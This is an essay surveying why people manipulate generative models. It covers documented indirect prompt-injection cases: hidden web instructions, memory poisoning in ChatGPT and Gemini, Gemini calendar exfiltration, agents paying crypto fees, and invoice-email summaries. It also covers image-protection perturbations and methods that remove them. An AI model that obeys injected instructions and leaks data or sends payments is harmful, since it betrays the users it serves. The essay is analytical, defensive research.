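People plant such instructions on the open web, though few pages contain them. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, 2026) analysed 1.2 billion web addresses and confirmed about 15,300 injections on 11,700 pages, or roughly one page in 100,000. About 70% of the injections were in page code that browsers never display. Many had no criminal purpose. Some site owners wanted to protect their content from AI systems or detect AI visitors, and others wanted to influence their reputation.

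In April 2026 Google published a similar search of an archive that takes in two to three billion pages a month. It found pranks, advice to AI summarisers, promotion, and a smaller number of attempts to steal data or delete files. Most were crude, but the malicious ones increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google began by searching for well-known phrases, so it would have missed instructions that were worded less obviously.

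### Promotion and false claims

The best-documented motive is advertising. Microsoft (2026) examined links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts from 31 companies, in fields including health, finance and legal services. The companies had put these prompts behind buttons labelled "Summarize with AI". Clicking a button opened the user's assistant with a prompt already filled in, containing a request for a summary and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. Many assistants keep such memories across conversations, so one click could influence advice weeks later.

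All 31 companies were real businesses, and Microsoft traced the technique to free tools that their makers advertise as a way to get cited by AI. This is strong evidence of motive, because the companies tried the technique on real customers. The evidence that it works is weaker, because Microsoft reports that the effect varied between assistants and over time. Microsoft's example of a finance chief who signs a multi-million contract on biased advice is hypothetical.

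Johann Rehberger got ChatGPT to store false memories that its user was 102 years old and lived in the Matrix, and ChatGPT took them into account in every later session. Techzine's *A new hack corrupts Gemini’s long-term memory* describes how he later planted lasting memories in Google's Gemini too, despite defences against this.

Promoters may not need hidden instructions. Marketplace's *How easy is it to game AI search results?* (2026) mentions a researcher who invented a deodorant brand and got ChatGPT to recommend it over real products. ConsumerAffairs' *AI can recommend fake companies just as confidently as real ones* describes a test in which the marketing agency Fractl gave nine models simulated search results that listed an invented company beside five real ones. Six models recommended the invented company in 94% to 100% of runs. Claude Fable 5, the newest, consistently left it out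 and explained that it could not verify the company. Fractl added the company to the search results itself, whereas a real promoter would first have to get it listed there.

Even a clearly labelled advertisement can change a model's answer. Researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai gave 12 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic 33 medical cases, some preceded by a drug advertisement. According to ConsumerAffairs' *Drug ads can influence AI treatment recommendations, study finds*, the models chose the advertised drug in 47.6% of responses with the advertisement and 35% without it. In four combinations of model and case, the share rose from zero to 100%. Google's models shifted most on average, and Anthropic's shifted very little.

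The models generally resisted advertisements for inferior or unsupported treatments, but advertisements influenced them when several drugs were reasonable. This influence is hard to detect because a doctor who checks the answer will find nothing wrong with it. HealthDay's *AI Health Advice Can Be Influenced By Drug Advertising, Study Warns* (2026) adds that responses choosing the advertised drug repeated 53% of the advertisement's claims in their reasoning, while only 30% of responses mentioned the advertisement as a reason. Such an advertisement changes what the model tells its users, as an attacker would want, but it isn't an adversarial example, because nobody designed it to make a model err and the answer was medically sound.

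Users may not notice such influence. In *You probably wouldn’t notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads*, Tang and Shin (2026) studied a chatbot with undisclosed advertisements in its replies, and many participants said it had affected their decisions. The advertisements were built into the chatbot, so the result is evidence about how much users trust replies, not how easily an outsider can change them.

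Other people want to spread a claim. Landymore (2026), in *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop*, recalls a BBC journalist who got ChatGPT to repeat to other users his made-up claim that he was a champion hot-dog eater. The article is mainly about scam shopping sites, a more profitable kind of falsehood. The company Podqi asked three chatbots where to buy about 151 brands. Sites that sold knockoffs or impersonated real shops appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. Of the answers that showed such a site, 57% recommended it and 9% warned against it. These figures don't show that the fraudsters designed their sites for chatbots, because the sites may have appeared for the same reasons that they appear in ordinary search results.

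### Private data and unwanted actions

An assistant that can read a user's files may also be able to leak them. The Hacker News' *Google Gemini Prompt Injection Flaw Exposed Private Calendar Data via Malicious Invites* (2026) describes a demonstration by the security company Miggo in which the attacker sends the victim a calendar invitation with instructions in its description. The instructions take effect only when the victim asks Gemini an ordinary question about their schedule. Gemini then reads the invitation, writes a summary of the victim's private meetings into a new calendar event, and gives a harmless reply. The attacker could open the new event in many company calendars. Google has since fixed the flaw.

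The attacker here wants the reply to look normal and benefits from something the assistant does that the user doesn't see. In NIST's terms, this is a privacy compromise, although the attacker achieves it by first making the system misbehave.

Agents that can spend money are another target. SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning* describes two websites that the security company Zscaler found. One offered a software library to programmers and contained hidden instructions for AI agents to pay a small licence fee in cryptocurrency. Zscaler thinks the fee, a few dollars at most, was meant to stay within an agent's spending limit. Zscaler tested the page on an agent running each of 26 models, and the agent paid when running four of them: two versions of Llama, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The attacker's wallet had received some payments, but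 none matched the fee, so there is no sign that the page earned anything.

Zscaler's figure of four out of 26 models isn't directly comparable with the far higher success rates in the survey, because Zscaler counted how many models one page deceived, while the benchmarks measure how often a range of attacks succeeds.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* lists examples that Forcepoint found on live web pages. One was meant to send \$5,000 through PayPal, another to obtain secret access keys and a third to delete the user's files. Another was meant only to make the AI credit a particular person for the page's content and recommend their consulting services. Forcepoint also found the same templates on several websites, which suggests shared tools, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold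 in the wild* (2026). But neither Forcepoint nor Google found evidence of sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

A web page can also mislead an agent with false claims, as it would a person. Manic (2026), in *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time*, reports that agents using nine models bought an obviously fake deal in 37% of 6,156 shopping runs, though Claude Opus never did.

Security researchers keep finding new ways to break AI agents. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, counts four teams that did so in four different ways within ten days in July 2026. In May 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) and five partner agencies, including David C's employer, published joint guidance on adopting AI agents carefully.

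### Comparison with the compressed picture

One recent case closely resembles the scenario that Kos and colleagues proposed in 2017, in which a picture of a kitten turns into a request for money. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* reports that the security company Barracuda described an invoice email with hidden instructions for the AI that summarises the inbox. The AI was instructed to add an urgent task to change a supplier's payment details. An employee who trusted the summary might then wire money to the attacker.

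| | Compressed picture | Invoice email |
|---|---|---|
| Who supplies the input | A stranger, through a web page | A stranger, by email |
| Who gives it to the model | The sender, who sees a kitten | Software that summarises the inbox |
| Who relies on the output | The sender's friend | The employee |
| Why they trust it | It comes from a friend | It comes from their own assistant |
| What stays hidden | A small change to the pixels | Text that the mail program doesn't display |
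| What the attacker must know | The codec in detail | Roughly how assistants respond to text |

In both cases the attacker controls an input, cannot change the output directly, and benefits because the output seems to come from a source the victim trusts. These conditions are easier to meet in the newer case. The kitten scenario needs two friends who share a learned codec, whereas many people already use assistants that read their email. The attacker also doesn't have to compute anything, and can send the same text to thousands of people without knowing which assistant they use.

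Checking the output is harder for the employee who receives the email. Software can compare a codec's output with its input, but a summary should differ from the email, and there is no single correct recommendation for a supplier. The employee could read the whole email, but they use a summary to avoid doing that, and they wouldn't see the hidden text anyway.

Software can instead compare what the person sees with what the model receives. Barracuda recommends removing hidden elements and invisible characters before an email reaches the AI. This would also remove most of the injections that Khodayari found, since they are in code that browsers never display. It would not remove instructions in plain view or the drug advertisements.

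The comparison is weaker on concealment, because an attacker can change the kitten's pixels only a little but can hide several paragraphs of text, as long as the software doesn't display them. If an agent browses by itself, nobody looks at the page, so the attacker may not need to hide anything.

A decoder also only produces a picture, which a person or another program has to act on, while an agent can make the payment itself. A friend then has no chance to wonder why someone who loves kittens is suddenly asking for money. The calendar attack didn't require anyone to believe a false statement.

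### Whether injection is a different problem

Injection arguably has little to do with adversarial examples. When a tiny change to a picture of a herd of horses makes OpenFlamingo describe a giraffe drinking from a bucket, the model has misidentified what is in the picture. A model that follows a hidden instruction in a CV has interpreted the text correctly, but wrongly treats the applicant as authorized to give it instructions. Better perception would fix the first error but not the second. David C compares an injected model to a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its special permissions for someone who has fewer. NIST's taxonomy also separates the two, listing evasion only under predictive AI.

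Bagdasaryan and colleagues make a similar distinction from the attacker's perspective. They write that conventional adversarial examples aim to change a model's behaviour completely, whereas their own altered pictures leave the chatbot able to discuss what the pictures show.

The broad definition of an adversarial example covers both injected instructions and perturbations. Approving an unqualified applicant is a wrong output, whatever caused it. Bagdasaryan's images belong to both categories, because they contain an instruction added through a standard search for perturbations.

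A company that wants an assistant to recommend it gains as much from a hidden sentence as from altered pixels, so the reply is right that the prompts Microsoft found are good evidence of a motive to manipulate a generative model's output. But the objection still holds for methods, since we can't infer from the success of hidden text whether a barely altered photograph would fool the same assistant.

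The difference also matters for defence. David C advises developers to assume that a model can be confused and to limit what it can do, and passes on the rule that a model processing someone's material should have only that person's privileges. Under this rule, an agent reading a stranger's web page could not pay anybody or open the user's calendar, whether the page contained hidden text or an altered picture. But the rule does not restrict what the model tells the user. Forcepoint considers an AI that can only summarise to be low-risk, yet in the invoice case the attacker needed only a summary, because the employee would make the payment.

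## Altering one's own images to prevent copying and editing

A painter who posts work online can perturb it first so that a generative model imitates it badly. Here the person altering the input is defending themselves against the model's user. The perturbation only has to spoil the output, which usually takes a smaller change than producing a plausible false picture, as an attacker swapping one message for another must do. However, the model's user can see that the output is spoiled and look for a way to remove the perturbation, whereas the sender of a swapped message has no reason to suspect one.

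### Imitated styles and faked pictures

Image models trained on billions of pictures can already imitate famous painters. To imitate somebody less well known, a user fine-tunes the model by training it a little longer on that person's work. Shan, Cryan and colleagues (2023) note in *Glaze* that this can take as few as 20 pictures and under 20 minutes on a cheap graphics card. In the first well-known case, a Reddit user used this method to copy the style of the American artist Hollie Mengert and gave the model away.

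Many artists live on commissions and find customers by showing their work online, so they can't easily withdraw it. A protective tool is meant to let them keep posting. Shan and colleagues surveyed 1,207 people, nearly all of them artists. Over 95% of the artists posted work online, and 53% of those had cut back on posting or expected to. Of the artists in that 53%, 55% thought posting less would significantly affect their careers.

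Other people fear that someone will make fake pictures or recordings of them. *Anti-DreamBooth* (Van Le, Phung and colleagues, 2023) addresses the misuse of DreamBooth, a fine-tuning method that learns a face from a few photographs and then generates new pictures of that person. *Raising the Cost of Malicious AI-Powered Image Editing* (Salman, Khaddaj and colleagues, 2023) is about somebody downloading a single photograph and editing it with a text prompt. A model can also clone a voice from a recording, and a speaker could add faint sound to the recording to prevent this.

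Salman and colleagues want to make faking images harder for people who lack the skill to do it in Photoshop. They don't expect to stop fakes altogether, since skilled people can still make them. There is plenty of demand for this kind of protection. According to the website of LightShed, a method for removing it, Glaze and its companion tool Nightshade have been downloaded over 8.8 million times in total. Few of the other motives for manipulating a generative model are supported by as much evidence.

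### Moving a picture's code

A latent diffusion program encodes a picture before editing it, so a latent attack on its encoder can disrupt the edit. PhotoGuard, the tool that Salman and colleagues built, searches for the perturbation

$$\delta = \arg\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \|\mathcal{E}(x + \delta) - z_{\text{target}}\|_2^2$$

where $\mathcal{E}$ is the encoder and $z_{\text{target}}$ is, for example, the code of a plain grey picture. The limit $\epsilon$ is 16 brightness levels out of 255, or about 0.06 per pixel. The diffusion model then works from a code close to that of a grey picture and has little of the photograph to build on.

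In one example, a user wants to turn a photograph of two men watching tennis into a wedding picture. With the perturbed photograph, the result has visible flaws but still shows two men in wedding suits, because the model also follows the text prompt. A stronger version of PhotoGuard therefore searches for a perturbation that makes the whole editing process return a grey picture, regardless of the prompt. With this perturbation, the wedding suits disappear as well. To save memory, the method backpropagates through only a few of the denoising steps.

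Salman's group made 60 edits with Stable Diffusion, an open latent diffusion model, and compared the results with and without protection on a similarity scale where 1 means identical. The edits scored 0.58 with the encoder version, 0.50 with the stronger one, and 0.75 with random noise of the same strength. The design of the perturbation clearly matters, but these scores measure only how much the edit changed. A different wedding picture might be just as harmful, and no user study tested whether people found the protected edits convincing.

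Glaze also moves the code, but it concentrates on style. Shan and colleagues argue that a general shift wastes most of the perturbation on shapes and positions, which an imitator doesn't need. Nobody can define "style" mathematically, so they avoid having to. They use an existing model to repaint the artwork $x$ in another style $T$, such as Van Gogh's, and call the result $\Omega(x, T)$. The two pictures show the same scene, so their codes should differ mainly in style. Glaze then searches for

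$$\min_{\delta} \|\Phi(x + \delta) - \Phi(\Omega(x, T))\|_2^2 \quad \text{such that} \quad \text{LPIPS}(x, x + \delta) < p$$

Here $\Phi$ is the encoder, and LPIPS is a learned measure of how different two pictures look to a person. A model fine-tuned on the perturbed pictures learns a blend of the artist's style and the decoy. Shan and colleagues think even a partial shift helps, because an imitator has little use for a muddled style.

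A total of 1,156 artists judged the results. With the limit on alterations set to $p = 0.05$, about 93% rated the protection successful, compared with about 5% when the imitator trained on unaltered pictures. More than 92% of the artists would post pictures altered this much, and about a third accepted $p = 0.2$, at which the changes are plainly visible. The share who rated the protection successful stayed above 90% when the imitator used a different encoder, and was 87% when only a quarter of the artist's pictures were protected. Adding noise or JPEG compression lowered this share only to about 87%, partly because these steps also spoiled the imitations, and the artists counted a poor imitation as successful protection.

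### Raising the denoising error

Anti-DreamBooth attacks the learning process instead of the code. A diffusion model learns by guessing the noise that someone has added to a picture. Van Le and colleagues search for a perturbation that makes those guesses as wrong as possible:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le 0.05} \; \mathbb{E}_{t, \epsilon}\, \|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c)\|_2^2$$

In this formula, $\epsilon$ is the added noise, $x_t$ is the perturbed photograph after $t$ steps of noising, $c$ is the text prompt, and $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network's prediction of that noise. Fine-tuning the model on the perturbed photographs then makes it worse at reproducing the real face.

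The opponent's network changes as it trains on these photographs, so a perturbation designed for the original network may stop working. Van Le's group therefore simulates the opponent's training. They fine-tune a temporary copy of the model on clean photographs, use that copy to strengthen the perturbation, train the main model on the perturbed photographs, and repeat.

The test used photographs of 50 people from a public collection, with four protected pictures of each. In a user study, 40 participants looked at six generated pictures per person. The average number of good-quality pictures fell from 4.72 to 0.42, and the number showing the right person fell from 3.70 to 1.16.

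The protection is much weaker if the opponent processes the photographs first or finds some clean ones. The table gives the share of generated pictures in which software found no face, and the similarity of the remaining faces to the real person:

| What the opponent trains on | No face found | Similarity to the person |
|---|---|---|
| Four unprotected photographs | 7% | 0.63 |
| Four protected photographs | 63% | 0.33 |
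| The same, after light JPEG compression | 19% | 0.49 |
| The same, after heavier JPEG compression | 8% | 0.59 |
| The same, after strong blurring | 7% | 0.59 |
| Two protected and two unprotected | 29% | 0.53 |
| One protected and three unprotected | 8% | 0.61 |

Van Le and colleagues say that blurring and compression weaken the defence only slightly, because the fakes still scored poorly on a general measure of image quality. That assessment is too generous to the defence, since people who fear fake pictures of themselves care mostly about being recognised in them. Heavier compression restored nearly all of the likeness, and a recognisable fake can do harm even if it is slightly blotchy.

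### The weakness of the autoencoder

Both kinds of protection were designed for models that work on codes. Xue and Chen (2024), in *Pixel is a Barrier*, asked whether they also work on diffusion models that process pixels directly. They perturbed pictures by up to 16/255, separately for each model, and measured how far the edited pictures were, as a group, from clean ones. Higher scores are worse:

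| Model | Works on | Clean input | Perturbed input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Codes | 44 | 225 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Codes | 45 | 226 |
| DiT | Codes | 131 | 220 |
| Guided Diffusion | Pixels | 109 | 110 |
| DeepFloyd IF, first stage | Pixels | 186 | 188 |
| DeepFloyd IF, second stage | Pixels | 85 | 86 |

The models that work on pixels were almost unaffected. Xue and Chen attribute the difference to the encoder, and cite measurements in which the code changed up to ten times as much as the pixels. As a rough illustration, if an edit begins by adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, a pixel change of 0.06 is about an eighth of that noise, and the network has learned to remove noise of many strengths. If an encoder first enlarges the change tenfold, it becomes 0.6, which is more than the noise.

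Designed perturbations can survive noise better than this comparison suggests, as attacks on diffusion cleaners have shown, and a stronger search might still find some that work on pixel models. Xue and Chen did try attacking the complete editing process, but that also failed. Their result explains why Glaze could survive a change of encoder in its own tests and still be vulnerable to a pixel model, which has no encoder to target.

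An opponent can also use a pixel model only to clean the picture, as DiffPure does for a classifier. Xue and Chen cleaned protected pictures with DeepFloyd IF and passed the results to Stable Diffusion. Against AdvDM, an early protection that raises the denoising error, cleaning lowered the score from 297 to 161, about the same as the 166 for unprotected pictures. Cleaning with a latent diffusion model or with JPEG compression barely changed the score, leaving it at 300 and 296 respectively.

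Using a diffusion model to remove adversarial changes from images is more useful for copying them than for defending a classifier, because a copyist only needs images good enough to train a model on.

### Removing the protection with ordinary tools

*Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (Hönig, Rando and colleagues, 2024) reports the most damaging test of these tools. It tested Glaze, Anti-DreamBooth and Mist, another tool that targets the encoder, using only methods that an unskilled forger could apply. The most effective method, Noisy Upscaling, adds random noise to the protected picture and then enlarges it with a standard upscaling program. Developers trained that program on noisy pictures, so it removes the noise and much of the perturbation with it. Shan's group had found that Glaze survived JPEG compression followed by upscaling, but Hönig and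 colleagues found that the upscaling program magnifies compression errors, so the earlier test had used a poor version of the method.

They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on 18 pictures by each of ten artists, five historical and five contemporary. Five paid online workers then compared each imitation made from protected pictures with one made from unprotected pictures. If the protection had no effect, the workers would prefer the imitation made from protected pictures 50% of the time. With Noisy Upscaling, the median preference rate was above 40% for all three tools. Noisy Upscaling worked about equally well for historical artists (42.2%) and contemporary ones (43.5%), so it didn't depend on the model having already learned the style.

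Glaze did worse than expected even when nobody tried to remove it. With a popular fine-tuning program that differed slightly from the one Glaze's developers had used, workers preferred the imitation made from protected art in 30% of cases. Hönig and colleagues calculate that the original study implied a figure of at most 10%.

This result is hard to compare with the 93% success rate in the Glaze study because Shan's group asked artists whether an imitation had failed, while Hönig's group asked the public which of two imitations was better. Artists may notice failures that the public would miss. Hönig and colleagues wanted to recruit artists, but most of those they approached were reluctant to join a study that would expose the tools' limits. They argue that the public's view matters because the public buys the art. This is a fair argument about lost income, but a weaker one about an artist's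 objection to having their style copied at all.

The tools' makers, Shan, Wu and colleagues (2023), ran the code of an earlier removal method and reported several limitations in *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS*. They conceded more about Noisy Upscaling, confirming in a reply on the Glaze website that it had a significant effect on Glaze version 1 and some effect on version 2.0. But they point out that it replaces many of the artist's pixels with ones generated by a model, so removing more of the perturbation also removes more of the style. Faces and textured or high-contrast art are damaged most, while smooth, flat-coloured art such as cartoons is easier to clean. The makers released version 2.1 to resist the method, and the site now offers Glaze 2.2.

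### Learning to recognise the perturbation

Noisy Upscaling treats every picture alike. Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025), in *LightShed*, instead exploit the fact that anyone can download the protection tools. An opponent can run a tool on their own pictures to get matching clean and protected copies, and train an autoencoder on the pairs to output only the perturbation $\hat\delta$. To clean a stranger's picture $x$, they compute

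$$x_{\text{clean}} = x - \hat\delta$$

The method flagged 99.98% of pictures protected with Nightshade, which is designed to corrupt models trained on those pictures, and raised no false alarms on ordinary pictures. Foerster and colleagues report that it also works against Glaze, and that a single trained model can recognise several kinds of protection.

*Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) argues that the perturbations existing tools produce are easy to learn because they have a regular structure, much simpler than the pictures they protect. It suggests designing less regular perturbations. That might help for a while, but as long as the tool is public, an opponent can generate new pairs and train again. Keeping the tool secret would prevent this, but then artists couldn't use it.

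Opponents may not need such training. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) uses FLUX, a general image model, to clean pictures without any matching pairs. *Purify Once, Edit Freely* (2026) examines the case where the owner designs the perturbation for one model and the opponent has another. Once the opponent has successfully cleaned the picture, they can edit it as many times as they like.

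PhotoGuard and similar tools need a copy of the model, but the parameters of today's commercial editors are secret. *MIRAGE* (2026), whose targets include OpenAI's GPT-Image and Google's Nano Banana, reports that none of the existing methods it tested protects pictures against such editors. It puts the cost of one alternative to PhotoGuard and similar tools at over \$50 per image.

*MIRAGE* proposes altering a picture so that the editing service's moderation rejects it by mistake. This is a sensible target because the owner only has to trigger a yes-or-no decision, like a classifier's label, rather than control the generated picture. But the alteration wouldn't stop an opponent who runs an open model without moderation, and the service might also refuse the owner's harmless edits.

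### Steering the copy to a chosen result

Some people want to choose what a model produces from their images, not only spoil the copy. According to Chicago magazine's *The Great AI Art Heist*, the artist Karla Ortiz, who helped develop Glaze, wished for a tool that would make a model produce bananas whenever someone put her name in a prompt. A chosen result could also help prove misuse, because if a model keeps producing the same unexpected pattern, the owner has evidence that someone trained it on the protected pictures.

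Van Le's group tried to steer DreamBooth towards another picture and had little success. In *Targeted Data Protection for Diffusion Model by Matching Training Trajectory*, Lee, Koo and colleagues (2025) think this failed because each perturbation was designed for the model at one point in training, and later training diluted its effect. Their method, TAFAP, tries to control the whole course of training.

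They first fine-tune a model on pictures of the target identity and save its parameters at every step. They then start from a randomly chosen saved step $i$, train for $k$ steps on the protected pictures, and adjust the perturbation to minimise

$$\frac{\|W_{i+k}^{\text{protected}} - W_{i+k}^{\text{target}}\|_2^2}{\|W_{i+k}^{\text{target}} - W_i^{\text{target}}\|_2^2}$$

The numerator measures the distance between the two models' parameters $W$ after these steps. The denominator measures how far the target model moved in the same period, so that fast and slow stages of training count equally. After 2,000 rounds, training on the protected pictures changes the model in much the same way as training on the target would.

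With changes of up to 0.05 per pixel, the generated faces resembled the target more than the person in the photographs:

| Protection | Similarity to the protected person | Similarity to the target |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.54 | 0.04 |
| Targeted Anti-DreamBooth | 0.23 | 0.15 |
| TAFAP | 0.20 | 0.39 |
| TAFAP, after medium JPEG compression | 0.37 | 0.19 |
| TAFAP, after halving and restoring the size | 0.50 | 0.23 |

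Software found a face in every picture, with about the same quality as without protection. This targeted result is much better than those of earlier methods. Lee and colleagues also conclude that the protection survives ordinary processing, but halving the picture's size and enlarging it again brought the likeness almost back to its unprotected level. Blur, compression and resizing are also weaker tests than the diffusion cleaners that defeated other tools.

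If the target is a real person, someone trying to make fake pictures of one victim will end up with fake pictures of another. An invented face or an abstract pattern avoids this. Lee and colleagues also tried a chaotic pattern, which appeared clearly in the generated pictures.

### Protection that cannot be updated

Hönig and colleagues consider artists inherently disadvantaged, whatever protection tool they use. An artist has to choose a perturbation before publishing, and it has to work against every model and cleaning method that anyone might use later. An opponent can save the picture and wait for a method that defeats the perturbation. The artist can replace the file on their own website, but not the copies in archives or on other people's computers. Hönig's group expects the same problem with protection for video and audio.

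Suppose that each year there is a 20% chance that somebody publishes a method that defeats a given protection. A picture then has an 80% chance of staying protected for one year, but only a 33% chance of staying protected for five ($0.8^5$). The real history is less favourable than this example, because the components of Noisy Upscaling already existed when the three tools came out.

Shan and colleagues described Glaze from the start as a temporary measure while artists wait for legal remedies, and they acknowledged that established artists have already lost control of their older work. Temporary protection may still be useful. More than 81% of the artists they surveyed said their style had changed over their careers, and half of those were less worried about theft of their old styles. For them, a year or two of protection could cover the period that matters most. It is less useful to people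 who fear fake pictures of themselves, because a face changes slowly and a humiliating fake can do harm at any time.

Salman and colleagues suggest that the companies that develop image models could provide the perturbations themselves and train each new model to fail on them, so that old protection would keep working. This would remove the owner's disadvantage, but only with companies that agreed to take part. An opponent could still use a model from a developer who refused, or remove the perturbation from the picture before giving it to any model.

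The Glaze developers compare their tool to antivirus software and spam filters, which are useful even though attackers sometimes get past them. The comparison holds for casual copyists, who may give up when the first attempt fails, but not for pictures already online. An antivirus update protects a computer that was previously vulnerable, while a new version of Glaze does nothing for a picture that an opponent has already saved.

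Hönig and colleagues also warn that a weak tool can leave artists worse off than no tool if it leads them to post work they would otherwise have kept private. An illustrator who must post to find customers loses only some image quality and a few minutes of computing per picture, so even weak protection is worth having. But an artist who was about to withdraw their work may leave it exposed because they trust the tool to provide protection it can't. The survey suggests both groups are large. Hönig's group adds that protection varied widely between artists, and the tools give them no way to check how vulnerable their own style is.

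Clear warnings reduce this danger, and the Glaze site lists known attacks on the tool. But artists also hear about such tools from friends and news stories, which may leave the warnings out. The University of Cambridge quotes Foerster as saying that researchers must let artists know they are still at risk and work with them on better tools. Partial protection seems worth offering to people who would publish anyway, but it is a poor reason to publish something one would otherwise keep private.

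### Who counts as the attacker

These papers differ on who counts as the attacker. Xue and Chen call the protective perturbation an attack because it makes a model fail. Shan and colleagues call the imitation of an artist's style an attack and their own perturbation a defence. In *Purify Once, Edit Freely*, the attacker is the person who cleans and edits the picture. Foerster's group calls its own removal method an attack, although according to TU Darmstadt's *Light in the darkness*, the group's goal is to help artists develop stronger protection.

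In the technical sense, the artist is the attacker, because a protected picture is an adversarial example. This helps predict what will work, since an artist faces the same limits on perturbation size and the same problems with unfamiliar models as a saboteur. But being the attacker in this sense doesn't imply wrongdoing. Artists have a right to alter their own paintings, and the model fails only for somebody who uses the painting without permission.

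Judging whether an owner should alter an image this way requires asking what the model's user is entitled to do with the picture and who is harmed if the output fails, as well as what the owner intends. A company could perturb its product photographs so that a critic's editing software fails when the critic tries to make a lawful parody. A stock-photo seller could do the same to pictures that paying customers expect to edit. Both would be using the same method as PhotoGuard, and both might also describe it as protection.

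Making a model's encoder less sensitive to small changes in an image would protect honest users from sabotage, but it would probably also weaken the protection on pictures that artists have already published. Developers could therefore disable this protection without intending to copy anyone's work.

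## Would a real attacker choose an adversarial example?

Most people with a reason to manipulate a generative model have several ways to get what they want, and would use an adversarial example only if it served them better than the others. An artist who wants to show a painting online and discourage imitators is an exception, with few alternatives to perturbing the image. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) argued that researchers had largely skipped comparing adversarial examples with an attacker's other options.

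Gilmer's group was criticising work on defending classifiers. Well over fifty papers had assumed much the same attacker, who receives an ordinary input picked at random and can change it only slightly. Many claimed to improve security. The group looked for a real product or service whose attacker would need to keep the changed input indistinguishable from the original, and could not find a compelling example. They used OpenAI's broad definition of an adversarial example.

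### Five limits on the attacker's input

Gilmer and colleagues sort attackers by what they are free to supply:

| Constraint | What the attacker can supply | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable | A given input, with a change nobody can detect | None found |
| Content-preserving | A given input, with any change that keeps its content | An illegal stream of a boxing match that has to escape a copyright filter |
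| Non-suspicious | Any input that seems real to a person | A disguise that gets a banned visitor past a face-recognition camera and the guards |
| Content-constrained | Any input with a certain content or function | Spam that still advertises something, or malware that still runs |
| Unconstrained | Anything | A mask that unlocks a stolen phone |

How much the attacker can change depends on who is watching. Viewers of the illegal boxing match are on the attacker's side, so they accept a cropped picture or a wide border. The guards would stop a visitor who looked odd, but they have no picture of the visitor's real face to compare with the disguise.

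Gilmer and colleagues accept that a subtler change can help, because the attacker can deny it more easily or use it for longer. But an attacker who can't make an invisible change can usually make a visible one, or start from a different input.

The best-known adversarial example is the stop sign that a self-driving car misreads. Subtly altering the sign takes skill and effort, and may not work on the car's actual system. An attacker could instead knock the sign over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. Signs also fall over by themselves, so a self-driving car already has to cope with missing ones.

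The same reasoning applies to a cheque altered so that a bank's software reads a larger amount. A clerk who looks at the scan will see the real amount and reverse the payment, so an ordinary forgery may work better.

An attacker may succeed just by submitting ordinary, unaltered inputs until the model makes a mistake, which Gilmer's group calls the test set attack. If a classifier is wrong about 2% of ordinary pictures, this takes 50 attempts on average.

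Trying ordinary inputs until one fails is less useful against a generative model when the attacker wants a particular output. An attacker who only needs a digit to be wrong could compress photographs of invoices until a learned codec changes a digit, as HiFiC did with a photographed number. But no codec will turn an ordinary photo of a kitten into a payment request by chance, so an attacker who wants that output has to design the input.

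### Chance of success, gain and cost

A simple formula makes the comparison explicit. An attacker should choose the method with the highest value of

$$pG - c$$

where $p$ is the chance of success, $G$ is the gain and $c$ is the cost, including the attacker's time and the risk of punishment. An attack that would make a profit is still a poor choice if another would make more.

The kitten picture can be compared with an ordinary phishing message. All the numbers in this example are invented. The attacker wants people to send \$2,000 and posts a picture that a learned codec will turn into a payment request. Of the people who see it, 20% forward it to a friend. Of those pairs of friends, 5% use the right codec. The perturbation reaches the encoder intact in 30% of the remaining cases, and 10% of the friends who then see the request pay. The chance of success for each person who sees the kitten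 is

$$0.2 \times 0.05 \times 0.3 \times 0.1 = 0.0003$$

which is worth \$0.60. If the picture costs \$50 to make and 1,000 people see it, the attacker can expect a profit of \$550.

A phishing message persuades only one recipient in 1,000, but costs one cent to send. The expected profit from 1,000 messages is

$$1{,}000 \times (0.001 \times 2{,}000 - 0.01) = 1{,}990$$

dollars. The friend who sees the decoded request is a hundred times as likely to pay as the recipient of a phishing message, because the request seems to come from somebody they know. The attacker should still send the messages, because the other steps use up that advantage. Making the picture for free would raise its profit only to \$600. Wider use of the codec would matter far more. Once about 17% of the pairs used it, the picture would be the better choice.

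Real attackers would have to estimate these numbers, and some evidence suggests whether they are high or low. *How stealthy is stealthy?* (2025) reports that compression, software that detects attacks, and visible noise make adversarial images less likely to succeed in real use. Meanwhile, *Evaluating Large Language Models Ability to Automate* (2026) notes that language models can write persuasive text in many languages at minimal cost.

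Research papers rarely report how much money or human effort an attack takes. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) examined 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Only three gave a cost in money, and none counted human effort. Researchers usually count queries to the model instead, which can be misleading. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector, the winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608. But of the leading teams, the third-placed team was the first to submit its solution and the winners were the last. An attacker with little time might therefore prefer the third-placed team's method.

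### The motives compared

Gilmer and colleagues did not apply their scheme to generative models. The assignments in this table are therefore an interpretation, and some cases could reasonably go elsewhere:

| Aim | Who might examine the altered input | Closest constraint | Simpler way to the same end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change a compressed message | The sender, who never saw the original | Non-suspicious | A phishing message |
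| Sign one picture and later claim to have signed another | The other party to the agreement | Content-constrained | Claim that somebody stole the signing key |
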